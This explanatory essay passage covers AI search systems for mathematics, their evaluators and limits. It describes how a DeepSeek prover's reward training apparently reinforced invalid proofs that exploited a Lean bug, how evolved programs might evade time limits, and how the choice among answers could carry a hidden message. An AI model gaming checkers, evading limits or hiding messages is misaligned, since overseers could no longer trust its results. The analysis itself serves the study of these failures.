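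AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaTensor's method uses 47 but works only modulo 2. Other researchers have applied the approach to different problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes a search for grids that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code that calculates with encrypted data.

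| System | Options | Model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Three lists of small whole numbers | The exact rules of the game | Number of moves, and in one version running time | 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 |
| AlphaDev | Permitted processor instructions | Effects of the program on test inputs, with a learned estimate of its speed | Correctness, and either length or running time | Sorting routines in a standard library |
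| AlphaProof | Tactics, written as text | Lean's response to each tactic | Number of tactics in the longest branch of the proof | Three problems at the 2024 Olympiad |
| AlphaEvolve | Changes to part of a program | No separate model: it runs each program | Whatever the user's evaluator measures | 48 multiplications for 4×4 complex matrices |

AlphaEvolve is only partly closed. Its evaluator can be as strict as AlphaTensor's game, but the language models that propose changes have learned from text about the whole world. It also selects programs by their measured scores, so it can pick up effects that nobody modelled. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns mathematicians that AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the evaluation program measures. In some experiments each evolved program is itself a search, and the evaluator gives it a fixed amount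 of time so that it can't gain an advantage by running longer, unless it finds a way round the limit.

### When the proof checker is wrong

"Proved" has two meanings, as "win" does in chess. It can mean that a theorem follows from the axioms, or it can refer to an event on a computer, such as Lean reporting no errors. Developers train provers on events of this kind.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes whole proofs in Lean. In the last stage of training, the model received a reward of 1 for each proof that passed verification and 0 for each that failed. DeepSeek tested the model with version 4.9.0 of Lean, which had a bug.

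*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) explains how the bug worked. A tactic called "apply?" searches Lean's library for a result that might help. It can leave a placeholder where part of the proof should be, and Lean normally warns the user about the gap. But if the proof also contained a certain technical mismatch, Lean stopped before giving the warning or sending the theorem to the kernel to be checked, and the user saw no errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek's model that depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

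*LeanTree* (2025) had already called two of these proofs incorrect. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a further attempt, in which the smaller version of DeepSeek's model tried several tactics and fell back on "apply?" when they failed. The proof compiled and passed a scan for the keyword that marks a gap, but a check of its axioms showed that it relied on a placeholder axiom. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), the second version of DeepSeek's paper reports corrected results with the bug fixed.

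The invalid proofs are well documented, but it's less certain that training taught the model to produce them. *LeanTree* suggests that it might have, since the smaller version beat one almost a hundred times its size on some problems about cardinal numbers, where the bug could occur. Training could have this effect because it generates 32 attempts at each theorem and reinforces those that score better than the others. If one attempt in a thousand used the bug by chance, then on a theorem the model couldn't validly prove, there would be about a 3 percent chance that at least one of the 32 attempts used it. Training would then reinforce only the attempts that did. DeepSeek chose theorems that the model could sometimes prove, which would have weakened the effect.

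Like the five-in-a-row player that crashed its opponents, the prover would not have needed a model of why the trick worked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues claim more broadly that provers trained by reward will exploit any loophole that raises the reward. Three proofs can't establish that claim. A better test would be to count how often the model used the bug before and after it was trained by reward.

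AlphaProof's software needed an axiom that could close any goal, so that the search could work on one part of a proof at a time. Its designers restricted access to this axiom to discourage its use elsewhere. Lean checked every finished proof again, and another command confirmed that the proof used only three standard axioms. The designers also capped the size of numbers, because calculations with enormous ones could become unmanageable.

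### What people do before and after the game

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined about 10,000 formal problems from five collections and their variants, and found 398 faults that a computer could confirm, though some of the problems were copies of one another. One faulty problem was originally about a repeating sequence of letters and its shortest period, N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by zero places always leaves it unchanged, so nothing could meet the requirement. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could "solve" the problem in a few lines without any reasoning about sequences, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

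Someone therefore has to make sure the game matches the problem. For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, the language model Gemini supplied hundreds of guesses, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them. AlphaEvolve's users have to describe the problem and write a starting program, and they usually supply the evaluator too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they needed to specify before AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions.

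People also decide what to do with the answer, and they can read all of a 17-instruction sorting routine before they adopt it. The choice of answer could still carry a message. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 ways to multiply 4×4 matrices in 49 steps, and a choice among them could carry almost 14 bits, or about three letters. AlphaTensor's objective didn't reward sending a message, because nothing that happened after the game affected its score.

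### The general models of 2026

The strongest published results in mathematics now come from general language models. An early sign of this appeared in DeepSeek's own tests. On 15 problems from a competition for American school students, its specialised prover found formal proofs for six, while its general model DeepSeek-V3 answered eight correctly. The tasks differed, because the prover received the correct answer and had to prove it, while the general model only had to find the answer.

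The gap between general models and the hardest tests has since closed very quickly. FrontierMath, a problem set compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, includes some research-level mathematics problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved.

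On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI cautions that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to review the collection. Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. For now, the collection is better evidence of how much mathematics the model can write than of how many new theorems it has proved.

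AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof show that closed systems can solve some hard problems. FrontierMath is good evidence that general systems now solve more of them, at least in mathematics, although its problems call for answers and AlphaProof searches for proofs, so there has been no direct comparison. Both claims are easily confused with a third, that hard problems require general systems.

Neither result shows that hard problems require general systems. A model trained on text about law, cookery and football may use none of it when it proves a theorem. Developers also have commercial reasons to focus on models they can sell for many purposes, so we don't know how well a closed prover would do with the same resources. To find out, researchers could give a closed prover and a general model the same computing power and the same formal statements. They could also train a language model on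 mathematics alone and see how much worse it did.

There is some evidence that generality helps. AlphaProof relied on Gemini to translate its training problems, guess answers and invent variants to practise on. Hubert and colleagues add that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, whereas research also involves building theories with new concepts. Mathematicians could supply these, but then the work would still depend partly on their general intelligence.

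Yudkowsky's argument is about which systems people are likely to build first, so it doesn't depend on hard problems requiring general systems. If general models are the easiest way to prove a hard theorem, people will use them even where a closed prover would have been enough, and they will then have a system with a broad world model.

### Tasks without a cheap referee

Mathematical problems are unusually well suited to being posed as closed games. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve work only in parts of science that have an evaluator. Complex biology, medicine and social science often lack one that is cheap, clear and reliable.

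Many searches are impractical simply because each trial takes too long. AlphaDev went through up to 12 million programs to find a good one. If each trial took a day in a laboratory, 12 million would take about 33,000 years, or 33 years in a thousand laboratories at once. AlphaDev also relied on a physical measurement, the time a program took to run, but that measurement was fairly exact, almost immediate and almost free.

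A simulation costs less than laboratory tests, but a search will select candidates that the simulation overrates. Suppose that a program scores a million useless molecules with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The top molecule will typically score almost 5 through error alone. A drug that deserves a 3 would probably rank below it, and the problem gets worse as the program scores more molecules. Such searches are useful because researchers can test the top few molecules in the laboratory, but those tests, rather than the simulation, then determine which molecules work.

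A deeper difficulty is that scientists don't know all the rules. They run experiments to find out what will happen, and would have little need to if they could write all the rules down. The planner must therefore learn its model from the world, and its designer can't be sure in advance what that model will have to contain. For example, the results of a drug study may turn out to depend on whether patients take their pills, and so on what they believe about the drug.

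Running a company, which Ngo's list left open, is even harder to pose as a closed game. Nobody can list all the options, because a rival may succeed with a product or contract that no one had thought of. The score also depends on people. A company earns money only if customers decide to buy, so almost every decision affects profit through what customers believe. Scoring plans against a fixed set of imaginary customers would remove the reason to manipulate real ones, but the planner would then miss changes in what real customers want.

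Parts of a company's work can still be posed as closed games. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists data-centre scheduling, circuit simplification and more efficient training of language models among AlphaEvolve's applications. A delivery firm could pose route planning as a game if it had a good map and a fixed list of addresses, though someone would still have to notice if customers started collecting their own parcels.
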